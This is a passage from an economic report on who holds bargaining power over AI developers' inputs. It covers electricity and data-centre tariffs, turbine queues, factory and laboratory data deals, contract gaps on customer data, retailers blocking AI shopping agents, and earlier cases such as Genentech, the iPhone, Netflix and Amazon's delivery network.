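The forecasts matter to everyone on the grid because they influence how much generating capacity customers must pay for. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reported that an Ohio manufacturers' association thought the 13-gigawatt figure was at least 3.3 gigawatts too high. Three days later, AEP Ohio told the commission that the signed total was 7.4 gigawatts lower, so the manufacturers' suspicion looks justified.

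PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid and wholesale markets in all or part of 13 states, had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply. After utilities cut their demand forecasts, it might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. As with memory chips, inflated requests can make electricity look scarcer than it is, which helps sellers until buyers check whether the demand is real.

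### Power stations and turbines

Independent generators can charge whatever buyers will pay. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. The reactor can produce about 835 megawatts, and Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart. The companies didn't publish the price. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, every $10 per megawatt-hour that Microsoft pays above the market price will bring Constellation about $66 million more a year, or $1.3 billion over the contract.

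Constellation is less exposed to hold-up than a utility that builds a line to a single data centre. If Microsoft failed to pay, Constellation could sell the electricity to someone else through the grid. It would lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price, although that could be a lot of money if the market price fell.

The owner of an operating reactor is in an even stronger position, because the reactor earns the market price during negotiations. A buyer has to offer something better, such as a higher price or a guarantee that lasts for decades. The market has also been tight: Certrec, a compliance firm, reported that PJM's auction of generating capacity for 2027/2028 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what the grid needed.

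Private deals can add supply as well as compete for it. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, pointed to an October agreement between Google and Constellation for 890 megawatts of new nuclear supply, which no regulator had required. This equals only about 3% of the 30 gigawatts of extra data-centre demand that PJM expected between 2024 and 2030.

Most developers that want a new gas-fired power station have to join a queue for turbines, even if they plan to own the station themselves. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the large turbines. GE Vernova sells "slot reservations", which let a customer hold a place in the production schedule with a non-refundable payment and sign a firm order later. At the end of 2025 it had just over 80 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved, which is roughly four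 years of production at the rate it planned to reach during 2026, about 20 gigawatts a year.

The queue gives turbine makers pricing power similar to Micron's. They have good reason not to build too many factories, because the last boom in gas-fired power stations, around 2000, ended in a wave of cancelled orders. But a turbine maker has little influence over any particular AI developer, because it often sells to a utility or an independent generator and can't easily stop the electricity from reaching a data centre once it has delivered the turbine.

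### Bringing generation or accepting cuts

Regulators have been arguing about whether to require developers to bring new generation to the grid along with a new data centre, and whether to cut power to new data centres first in a shortage. Either condition would burden developers more than a minimum bill.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while the states regulate retail sales. In June 2026, FERC told PJM that its rules for connecting large customers appeared unjust or unreasonable. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the rules or explain how they would change them. It also gave PJM 30 days to report how it would ensure enough generation. The order suggested defining a large load as a new site with a peak demand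 of at least 50 megawatts that connects at high voltage and isn't part of a joint project with a power station.

FERC sent similar orders to five other grid operators. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). But the law firm White & Case noted that FERC claimed no new authority over the connection of large customers.

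Under PJM's own plan, a new data centre could connect without bringing new supply if it agreed to lose power first when the grid was short. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC had frozen PJM's emergency power auction ten days earlier, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

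The decision left PJM without a general duty to bring generation or a rule for cutting off new data centres first. In November, PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power stations together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Grid operators' filings that month also covered flexible demand and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. FERC may change these proposals.

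Developers can already choose to accept power cuts in some cases. A data centre that shares a site with a power station can reserve a fixed amount of reliable service from PJM's grid for at least a year, and PJM doesn't have to supply more than that, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). It can also choose a service that supplies power only when the grid has room, according to Mondaq's *FERC mandates new transmission services to accommodate data centers*. Accepting cuts makes sense for a developer that can pause a training run or switch to its own generators for a few hours, but much less for one whose customers expect an answer within seconds.

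### Whether power is the main constraint

Some of the largest buyers have said that chips are a bigger problem than electricity. In January 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that he had asked cloud companies about their power supply. They replied that they had started planning it five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

If that is right, electricity suppliers have less bargaining power than the long queues suggest. A cloud company with 100 megawatts and only enough chips to use 80 would pay a great deal for more chips but little for another 20 megawatts this year.

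There are reasons to discount the cloud companies' answer a little. Customers who want more chips have an incentive to tell a chipmaker that nothing else is holding them up. Wei was also talking to companies that had been securing sites for years, whereas a newer AI developer without powered buildings has to rent from them or join the back of the queue. TSMC also checks on the progress of data centres, which it would not need to do if their owners had solved every other problem.

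The power shortage is probably uneven. The largest cloud companies may be waiting for chips while a smaller developer in central Ohio waits for a power line. Utilities and generators have the most bargaining power in places like central Ohio, though a developer that can build elsewhere can avoid some of that pressure.

### Who holds the power, and what the terms cover

A utility can slow a developer down. AEP Ohio's moratorium lasted about two years, longer than most leads and delays that matter in AI. But it ended when the commission ordered the utility to lift it as soon as possible. The commission also decided which of the rival settlements would become the tariff.

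AEP Ohio got much of what it asked for, against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world. The commission protected it from the risk of building lines that nobody uses, largely for the sake of other customers. The utility has influence because it proposes the terms, carries out the studies and knows the state of the grid, but the regulator has the final say on price and on whether the utility can refuse to connect a customer.

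Utilities also have little reason to want AI to slow down. They typically earn a regulated return on the lines and substations they build, so a larger data centre usually means more profit. Voters in many places have rejected new data centres, but their complaints are mostly about bills, water and noise.

Almost all the conditions that AEP Ohio's data-centre tariff places on customers' conduct are electrical, and nothing in the tariff concerns what an AI system does or how its developer tests it. For example, a customer must not switch its load up and down in a way that disturbs the grid's frequency. AEP Ohio can disconnect a customer that breaks the technical rules and, with the commission's approval, can suspend service to a data centre that draws more than one megawatt above its contracted capacity.

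A utility manager worried about reckless AI development couldn't add a safety term to a contract on their own. AEP Ohio's tariff book gives no employee authority to change the terms on file with the commission or to make promises beyond them. The utility would have to ask the commission to approve the term, and the commission would have to decide whether AI safety was within its jurisdiction.

One condition goes beyond electricity. The operator of a mobile data centre must swear under penalty of perjury that neither it nor its affiliates are connected with a foreign adversary. AEP Ohio can disconnect the operator immediately if the utility believes in good faith that the statement is false. The condition concerns who the customer is rather than what its computers do, but it shows that a commission can approve a non-electrical term and let a utility enforce it by cutting off the power.

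An independent generator wouldn't need a commission's permission to ask for a safety test in a private contract. But it would have little reason to give up money for one, because it would bear very little of the harm that a badly tested model might cause.

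## Factories, laboratories and logistics: partnership deals and who keeps the data

Developers use up electricity and wear out chips, so they have to keep buying more. Factories, laboratories and delivery networks can offer them records to train models on, which last longer. Owners have to be more careful when selling these records, because a developer that has learned from them may need the owner less afterwards and can sell what it learned to the owner's competitors.

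### What process data contains

The controller on a plastic injection-moulding machine logs the temperature, the pressure and the length of each cycle. Another system records which parts failed inspection. A technician's notes may explain that the failures began when a supplier changed the plastic and stopped when someone made the mould four degrees hotter. A model with all three records could learn how to fix the fault. The controller's log alone would show the temperature rise but not the reason for it.

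Laboratory records show what chemists mixed, under what conditions and with what result, including the many reactions that failed. The most useful data for robots is video matched to the movements of the robot's arms and hands. Engineers often collect it while a person steers the robot remotely. Delivery companies have records of parcel scans, routes and the reasons for late deliveries.

Very little of the data from factories, laboratories and logistics is public. Language models could learn from the internet because people had already written billions of pages for others to read, but machine logs aren't written for readers, and a manufacturer that published its scrap rate would be helping its competitors. Scientific journals mostly publish experiments that worked. Some knowledge isn't recorded at all. For example, an experienced operator can hear that a machine is going wrong without being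 able to explain how they can tell.

The records are also hard to interpret. Two plants with the same machine may label its sensors differently, and a jump in a reading might only mean that someone moved the sensor. A developer that buys the records will often need help from the owner's engineers, which the owner can withhold even after handing over the data.

### Why process data is hard to sell

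In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic problem with selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they already have it and no longer need to pay.

Suppose a manufacturer's logs are worth 100 to a developer if they are good and nothing if they are bad. The developer can't tell which they are and thinks the chances are even, so it offers no more than 50. A manufacturer that knows its logs are good may refuse, while one with bad logs will accept. A developer that expects this will offer less than 50, or nothing.

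Arrow's paradox is most serious for secrets short enough to remember, such as the right temperature for a furnace. It is less of a problem for ten years of machine logs, because most of their value to a developer comes from their volume. The owner can give the developer one month of logs, less than 1% of the total, to train a small test model. The two can also sign a confidentiality agreement, ask a neutral company to test the data, or link the price to how much the model improves.

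Even so, once the developer has trained a model on the manufacturer's logs, it doesn't have to buy them again, and it can sell the improved model to the manufacturer's competitors. If those sales would cost the manufacturer 30 in lost profit, it shouldn't sell the logs for less than 30, even though copying the files costs almost nothing.

But if a competitor has similar logs and sells them first, the manufacturer loses the 30 anyway and gets no payment. Each therefore has a reason to sell before the other, and the developer can buy from whichever is more worried. The two would do better to refuse together, if competition law allowed it.

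### Learning from customers

A developer may not have to buy data if its customers send it in every working day. In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) warned that AI developers could learn a customer's business from its prompts, files and use of the model, and then launch competing products. They said it was unclear whether any developer does this now, but argued that developers have an incentive to do it because investors have valued them on the assumption of enormous growth, and taking over customers' markets is one way to deliver it.

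They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Customers' information improves the developer's model, which leaves open-weight alternatives further behind. Customers with worse alternatives then have to accept worse terms, including terms that give the developer more information.

One view is that software and law firms are most at risk, because what employees type into the model is close to what the firm sells. Manufacturers would be at risk later, once they have robots that collect data as they work, and they could end up paying for the robots that record how their plants run.

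A developer could get the information with the customer's consent, perhaps by paying for it or offering a model specialised in the customer's industry. If it were dominant enough, it could refuse to serve customers that won't share. It could also take the information secretly, by breaking its promises or finding gaps in them. Doing so secretly today would require storing a lot of customer data until the next training run, because a model's weights stay mostly fixed after release. Dinneen and Vagle expect this to change if models learn continually from use, which would leave less stored data to find.

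AI developers threaten factories less directly than they threaten law firms. A developer that learned everything in a steelmaker's logs would still need a steelworks to compete with the steelmaker. It could much more easily sell what it had learned to other steelmakers. The first steelmaker would then keep its plant and customers but lose any advantage it had from running the plant better than others.

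### What the contracts promise

OpenAI promises in its enterprise agreement not to use a customer's content to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Dinneen and Vagle think both promises are too vague.

Both companies define customer content as the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. In Anthropic's terms, an output is a response that the service generates to an input. If the developer produces a summary of thousands of conversations and never shows it to the customer, that summary may not count as a response, so the promise may not cover it. It's also unclear whether usage patterns count as inputs, since nobody "submits" them.

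The other gap is in what the developer promises not to do. Dinneen and Vagle ask whether it could use customers' information to write tests for new models, decide which model should answer which question, or train a separate safety filter. For example, a developer might notice its model giving one customer bad advice about a particular kind of pump, write 200 questions about pumps, and release whichever new model answers them best. It could argue that it hasn't trained on anyone's content, but its next customer would get better advice because of the first customer's pump failures.

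They recommend that the contract instead list what the developer may do with the information, such as counting the tokens the model generates, and forbid everything else. They also want the definition of customer content to include anything the developer infers from it.

A customer still needs enough bargaining power to get such a contract and to keep it, because AI companies usually reserve the right to change their terms and can set new ones with each model. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer Fable 5 to organisations that insist on zero data retention, a rule it says is necessary for safety work.

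Even a perfect contract may not deter a developer from misusing a customer's data, because only the developer knows what it trained on. Suppose it could gain 50 from the misuse and would have to pay 200 if the customer found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only 20. To make the misuse unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed 500 or the chance of discovery 25%. Dinneen and Vagle propose raising the penalty through damages set by law, and the chance of discovery through outside audits of training data. They doubt that the added penalty of losing other customers would be enough in every case.

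### Trade secrets and antitrust

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, but only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An owner that gives such information to an AI company without a confidentiality clause may lose the protection. An owner making a claim must also identify the secret precisely. Dinneen and Vagle think this requirement would defeat many claims, because what a developer learns from a customer is spread across millions of words, most of which aren't secret on their own.

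Some manufacturers might do better than this suggests. Courts know how to protect a specific secret, such as the exact recipe for a coating. A claim over ten years of sensor readings would be much harder to win, even if the readings were worth more to the developer.

If the owner won, a court would still have to choose a remedy. Removing one company's information from a trained model is far harder than deleting a file, and a judge is unlikely to order a whole model destroyed because of one customer. Dinneen and Vagle think an order to pay royalties is more realistic.

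American antitrust law offers the customer even less protection. It generally lets a company choose its customers, so a developer can insist on data sharing unless it does so to shut out rival AI companies. The customer therefore has no case before the developer enters its market. It rarely has one afterwards, because the developer's entry adds a competitor, which antitrust law is usually meant to encourage.

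European law also forbids dominant companies from exploiting their customers. The European Commission accused Amazon of using private data from its marketplace sellers to compete with them. Amazon promised to stop, and the EU later wrote a similar rule into its Digital Markets Act. But the Act's list of regulated services doesn't include AI services, and European cases can take years.

Dinneen and Vagle also suggest letting companies tell each other what data protections they have negotiated. AI developers know which customers got strong protections, but the other customers don't. Developers have improved their offers in the past when such terms became known.

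### Limits of the argument

Dinneen and Vagle concede that their prediction could fail for several reasons. Much of what makes a business work may be tacit knowledge, which a developer can't reconstruct from prompts. Customers can also run models on private clouds, use open-weight models, or use new methods that stop a developer from linking requests to a particular company. And competition among several frontier developers may leave none of them able to force customers to share data.

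At the end of 2026, competition is probably the strongest of these protections. Three developers are within months of each other in capability, so a manufacturer that dislikes one developer's data terms can go to another. This protects the manufacturer more from open pressure than from secret misuse, because it can't leave over something it doesn't know about.

A robot that learns by copying factory workers is designed to capture their tacit knowledge, at least the part that shows up in movement. This could weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gives a factory, which should otherwise be stronger than an office's because much of the skill is manual. An owner that wants to protect this knowledge would have to control the recordings made during training.

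### Factories

Google DeepMind announced a new robot model on 10 November 2026 in the post *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The company had tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot made by Apptronik, an American company, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Google model kept track of the job, and another controlled the robot's arms and hands.

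The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that Google didn't publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If each container counted as one attempt and the robot attempted one a minute, it would fail two or three times an hour.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports Apptronik chief executive Jeff Cardenas as saying that a few weeks of additional training had greatly improved Google's robot model, and that its performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line. If so, Google needed little data from that line. This is good for Mercedes as a buyer of robots, but it makes access to its lines worth less to Google. However, sorting brackets is a fairly simple job, and harder work may need much more local data.

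Mercedes has no direct control over Google's model, but it has invested in the robot maker, Apptronik. The trials followed that investment, according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars*. Apptronik's robot runs on Google's model and collects data in Mercedes's building, so Apptronik sits between the two companies much as cloud companies sit between chip plants and developers. The three companies haven't said publicly who may keep the recordings.

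Google has other robot makers to work with. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* names Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners and mentions more than 100 outside testers. Agile alone has installed over 20,000 robotic systems, according to Hernández Dalas's *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid* (2026). But the US government has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. A ban would leave developers with fewer suppliers in the American market and should strengthen Western robot makers, whether or not it helps the factories that buy from them.

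### Nvidia's open models

Many of the published industrial deals are with Nvidia, which has different interests from a frontier developer. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when models are cheap and more companies use them. It can afford to give models away to a manufacturer that will then buy computers to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily make the same offer, because they sell models. Manufacturers mostly deal with the two companies as ordinary customers, under contracts like those Dinneen and Vagle criticise.

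Siemens makes both factory equipment and the software that runs it. In January 2026 it expanded its partnership with Nvidia. Siemens promised hardware, software and hundreds of specialists in industrial AI, and Nvidia promised computing infrastructure, models and simulation tools. They chose a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, as the first site. Siemens' systems also run in many factories owned by other companies, which have to ask the same questions about Siemens that Dinneen and Vagle ask about AI developers.

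Under its agreement with Nvidia, LG will combine data and know-how from its factories around the world with Nvidia's computers and simulations, according to *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI* (Huang, 2026). It also plans a "physical AI data factory", which will use Nvidia's open models to generate training data for other companies. LG has its own family of AI models, EXAONE. It could sell the generated data and keep its most valuable production records to itself, although neither company has said that LG will do so.

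In July 2026, 22 Japanese companies and organisations said they intended to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, which builds open models for robots and other machines, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026). They include Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Sony. One of the models, Cosmos 3 Edge, is small enough to run on a computer inside a machine, and a company can adapt it to a particular robot in about a day.

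A shared open model could improve every member's bargaining position with the frontier developers by giving each one a fallback that already runs on its production line. The model only has to be good enough to keep the line running during a dispute. The members would still depend on Nvidia if the model ran well only on Nvidia's chips.

Getting the members to contribute their best data is harder. Suppose one company's failure records would make the shared model worth 10 more to each of 20 members, including itself, but the company would lose 15 because the records would help its competitors. The group would gain 185, but the company would have a net loss of 5, so it keeps the records. Fanuc and Yaskawa compete directly in industrial robots and would face this choice. A club could refuse access to members that contribute nothing, but this doesn't work if anyone can download the finished model.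 Open models are therefore more likely to be trained on data that companies don't mind sharing, such as how a robot picks up an ordinary box.

### Laboratories

Drug companies disclose more about the financial terms of their AI deals than manufacturers do, partly because the sums matter to their investors. In several of the best-known deals, the drug company pays the AI company.

In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Alphabet, announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion later, and Novartis $37.5 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion later. Isomorphic would also receive royalties. The upfront payments were only about 3% of the headline totals because most of the money depends on whether the drugs succeed. This is a sensible answer to Arrow's problem, since neither drug company could know in advance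 how good Isomorphic's models were.

Recursion, an American company with highly automated laboratories, has sold something closer to data. Its robots alter cells in many ways and photograph them, and the company uses AI to turn the images into a map of how genes and chemicals affect the cells. Roche and its subsidiary Genentech paid Recursion $150 million when they signed an agreement in 2021, and another $30 million in 2024, when they accepted a map of nerve cells. The buyers could examine a finished map before they accepted it, and they couldn't easily reproduce it without a similar laboratory.

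Lilly has also found a way to exchange the benefits of data without handing over the data itself. In September 2025 it launched TuneLab, which gives small biotechnology companies access to models trained on Lilly's own research data, which Lilly says cost more than $1 billion to produce. In return, the companies help train the models further through federated learning, in which each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the weights. Another company runs the system, so Lilly and its partners don't see each other's data.

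Federated learning reduces the problem Arrow described, because a company can measure how much its data improves the model without showing the data to anyone. Other users can still benefit from what the model has learned. Lilly can accept this because it controls who gets access, which members of an open-model coalition can't do.

OpenAI has also worked with drug companies and laboratories. In May 2024 Sanofi agreed to provide proprietary data for AI tools that it would build with OpenAI and a smaller company, Formation Bio. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed experiments, and the laboratory ran them and sent back the results. After more than 36,000 reactions, this process had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

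The Ginkgo project weakens the bargaining position of companies with large archives of old experiments. A developer that can order thousands of new experiments from an automated laboratory doesn't need to buy a drug company's records of similar ones. This works well for reactions that take hours, but clinical trials take years and need patients, so trial records should keep their value for longer.

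### Published terms

| Parties | What each side gives | Data rights | Exclusivity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz | Models; robots; production lines | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but Google has other robot partners | Mercedes invested in Apptronik; other terms undisclosed |
| Nvidia and Siemens | Computing, models and simulation; specialists, equipment and software | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
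| Nvidia and LG | Computing, open models and simulation; production data and know-how | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia and the Japanese companies | Open models; members' contributions undisclosed | Undisclosed for members' data | Models are open to others | Undisclosed |
| Isomorphic Labs and Lilly | Drug-design models; research programmes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Lilly pays $45 million, then up to $1.7 billion plus royalties |
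| Isomorphic Labs and Novartis | Drug-design models; research programmes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Novartis pays $37.5 million, then up to $1.2 billion plus royalties |
| Recursion and Roche/Genentech | Automated experiments and maps; drug-development expertise | Roche and Genentech gain rights to maps they accept | Covers neuroscience and one type of cancer | $150 million at signing; $30 million for a nerve-cell map |
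| Lilly and TuneLab users | Trained models; further training on users' data | Each side keeps its own data | Open to selected companies | Users pay with training instead of cash |
| OpenAI, Sanofi and Formation Bio | Models; proprietary data; software | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Experiment design; automated laboratory | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

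Of the columns that matter, the one on data rights has the most blanks. A manufacturer about to negotiate with Google or OpenAI can't look up what rights Mercedes or Sanofi obtained, the disadvantage Dinneen and Vagle want to remove.

### Whether retailers can refuse shopping agents

In logistics, the main dispute so far has been over access to online shops. Several AI companies offer agents that can browse a retailer's website and buy things for a user. The retailer still provides the goods and arranges delivery, but it may lose direct contact with the shopper.

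Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025 anyway, with an assistant that could shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August.

The main question in the appeal was who was accessing Amazon's computers, Perplexity or the user. Judge Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Comet runs on the user's own machine. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. It worried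 that a different answer might expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Amazon lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerns only a temporary order, and the case continues. The law firm Cooley warned in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that an agent would be at greater legal risk if it didn't go through the user's computer. The court also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service for shoppers. Using those terms against Perplexity might mean closing the accounts of Amazon's own customers, which would be expensive.

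The court didn't require Amazon to let agents in, either. In September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

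A technical block works only if the retailer can recognise the agent, which is harder when the agent looks like an ordinary browser than when it identifies itself. Browsers normally send a short identifying label, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would have shown Amazon when its assistant was active. Amazon spent many staff hours building tools to detect and block it.

Websites have changed what AI developers do by blocking their agents. The Information reported that many websites treated the early shopping agents from OpenAI and Google as bots and blocked them, and that most companies have since largely given up on agents that browse and buy like a person. Amazon itself still uses such an agent in its "Buy for Me" feature, which sends it to other retailers' websites unless they opt out.

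### Who pays whom

Amazon has a strong financial reason to keep AI shopping agents off its site. It sold about $56 billion of advertising in 2024, and advertisers won't pay to show products to software. Amazon has complained that it has to filter out AI visits before it can charge advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

Smaller retailers may reach a different decision even if they earn the same on each order. Suppose a retailer makes 5 from selling a product and 3 from showing adverts. An order through an agent brings in only the 5, so the retailer gains 5 if the shopper would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but loses 3 if the shopper would have come to its website anyway. Admitting agents is therefore profitable if more than three in eight agent orders are new business. That is unlikely for Amazon, where many people start their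 search, and much more likely for a shop that few people have heard of.

The same calculation affects who pays. In this example, a little-known shop would pay an agent up to 5 for a new order, while a retailer whose regular customers had switched to agents would want at least 3 in compensation. When OpenAI added purchases to ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a small fee for each sale. Few retailers could make the developer pay them instead. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats how money will change hands as an open question.

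Retailers haven't acted together. eBay has also restricted independent agents, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents*, but Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that other sites accept them. Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns* reports that Target agreed to work with Google's Gemini while warning its customers about purchases made that way. Each shop that accepts agents makes them more useful, which makes it harder for the others to stay out.

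Parcel carriers have less opportunity to refuse, because their customer is usually the retailer and a parcel looks the same whether a person or an agent ordered it. A carrier could charge retailers more if agents led to smaller orders or more returns, but that would be a charge for extra work, not for access to its network. Amazon is again an exception because it delivers many of its own parcels.

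### Which owners kept control

Lilly has kept the firmest control over its data. Its records stay on its own computers, it decides who can use the resulting models, and it had the money and staff to build those models itself. LG may be able to do something similar. Both can negotiate with a developer knowing they have a usable model if the talks fail.

Amazon has kept better control of its checkout than of its data. By November 2025 it had blocked several of OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, including two that fetch current information for ChatGPT's answers, according to Modern Retail (2025). But independent analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas wrote in a post quoted by Digiday that it was too late to stop AI companies from training on Amazon's data, because they already had it. A shop has to show its products and prices to the public, but it can refuse orders at any time.

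Mercedes's position is harder to judge without the contract. As a large buyer with a stake in the robot maker, it could probably have obtained good data terms if it asked for them. A supplier with 200 employees and one production line has much less bargaining power, because it can't train its own model and losing it would barely affect a developer.

Such a company can still run an open-weight model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to trust a contract to keep its data from the developer. Using a model some months behind the best is a serious disadvantage for a software company, but a smaller one for a plant that expects to keep its machines for 15 years.

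## Building or buying the assets instead: earlier platforms and AI developers now

A technology company that dislikes an asset owner's terms can try to build the asset itself or buy a company that has one, which economists call vertical integration. It can also pay a weaker supplier to become a serious competitor to the owner. An owner that believes the threat may offer better terms even before any of these plans succeeds.

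AI developers are now trying all of these options. Most of their projects are too new to judge, but earlier technology companies faced similar choices, and enough time has passed in some of those cases to see who gained.

### Genentech and Eli Lilly

In August 1978, scientists at Genentech, a two-year-old company, and at City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, made human insulin with bacteria. Genentech had no drug factory, sales staff or experience of getting a medicine approved, whereas Eli Lilly had all three. Lilly also sold about 80% of American insulin, which it extracted from pig and cattle pancreases.

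The companies signed an agreement the same month. Lilly paid $500,000 upfront and promised royalties of 8% of sales, with a quarter of the royalties going to City of Hope. Genentech was more impatient because it had little money and other groups were also close to making insulin, including one at the University of California that Lilly was funding.

American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. For every $100 of sales, Genentech received $6 and Lilly kept $92, from which it paid for manufacturing and marketing. Genentech did better with its next drug, human growth hormone. Few doctors prescribe it, so Genentech could afford to build the small sales team needed to reach them, and it began selling its own version in 1985.

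### Apple and the mobile carriers

Before 2007, American mobile carriers decided which phones worked with their services and had a large say in those phones' software. Verizon turned down Apple's terms for the iPhone, which reportedly included a share of customers' monthly fees and control over where the phone was sold. Cingular, soon renamed AT&T, accepted them.

When the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, AT&T was the only American carrier that offered it. In return for this exclusivity, Apple controlled the design and the software and received part of each iPhone customer's monthly bill. A year later, Apple gave up the monthly payments in exchange for a subsidy on each phone. It also opened the App Store, and the carriers got no share of the sales. Verizon began selling the iPhone in February 2011, after losing customers to AT&T for more than three years.

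Apple never built a mobile network, since it needed only one of the four national carriers to accept its terms, and the others then had to compete.

### Netflix and Comcast

Netflix also depended on networks it didn't own. Late in 2013, the connections that carried its films into Comcast's network became congested. By Netflix's measurements, average speeds for its viewers on Comcast fell from about 2.1 megabits a second in October to 1.5 in January.

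Netflix had already replaced part of the route by building its own network of servers. It offered to install them for free in broadband companies' buildings, but Comcast declined. Netflix couldn't replace the last stretch of Comcast's cable into about 20 million homes, many of which had no other provider as fast.

In February 2014, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection. Netflix's average speed on Comcast's network rose to 2.5 megabits per second by March. Netflix made similar deals with Verizon, AT&T and Time Warner Cable within months, so one successful demand for payment led to others. The prices are secret, but they don't seem to have hurt Netflix much, since it gained more than 5 million American subscribers that year.

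### The German carmakers and HERE

Audi, BMW and Daimler, which owned Mercedes, jointly bought Nokia's maps business, HERE, to avoid this kind of dependence. HERE supplied most of the built-in navigation systems in Western cars. When Nokia put it up for sale in 2015, the carmakers worried that a technology company would buy it and leave them dependent on Google or on a competitor in self-driving cars. Uber was reportedly among the bidders. The carmakers paid €2.8 billion and completed the purchase that December.

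They kept HERE open to other customers and later sold stakes to companies including Intel, Bosch and Mitsubishi. This gave every carmaker an alternative to Google's maps, but it didn't keep Google out of cars. Several carmakers adopted Google's dashboard software, and drivers could still use Google's maps on their phones. In 2023, Mercedes announced plans to build its navigation with Google's map data, although it still owned part of HERE.

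Buying part of HERE may still have helped Mercedes, because a carmaker that part-owns a good map can negotiate with Google more confidently than one with no alternative. The terms Mercedes obtained aren't public, so it's hard to tell how much difference HERE made.

### Amazon, UPS and FedEx

At Christmas 2013, UPS and FedEx delivered many of Amazon's parcels late. Amazon gave customers refunds and gift cards and began to build its own delivery network. In 2016 it arranged to lease 40 cargo planes from two airlines and got rights to buy shares in both. In 2018 it started recruiting small businesses to run fleets of delivery vans.

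FedEx ended its main American contracts with Amazon in 2019. FedEx could bear the loss because Amazon provided only 1.3% of its revenue, but Amazon could still deliver parcels through UPS, the postal service and its own vans. By 2022 Amazon was delivering more parcels in the United States than UPS.

UPS announced in January 2025 that it would cut the volume it carried for Amazon by more than half, because the work earned it too little. A few months later, FedEx agreed to deliver some of Amazon's large packages. So after a dozen years, Amazon still found some deliveries not worth doing itself.

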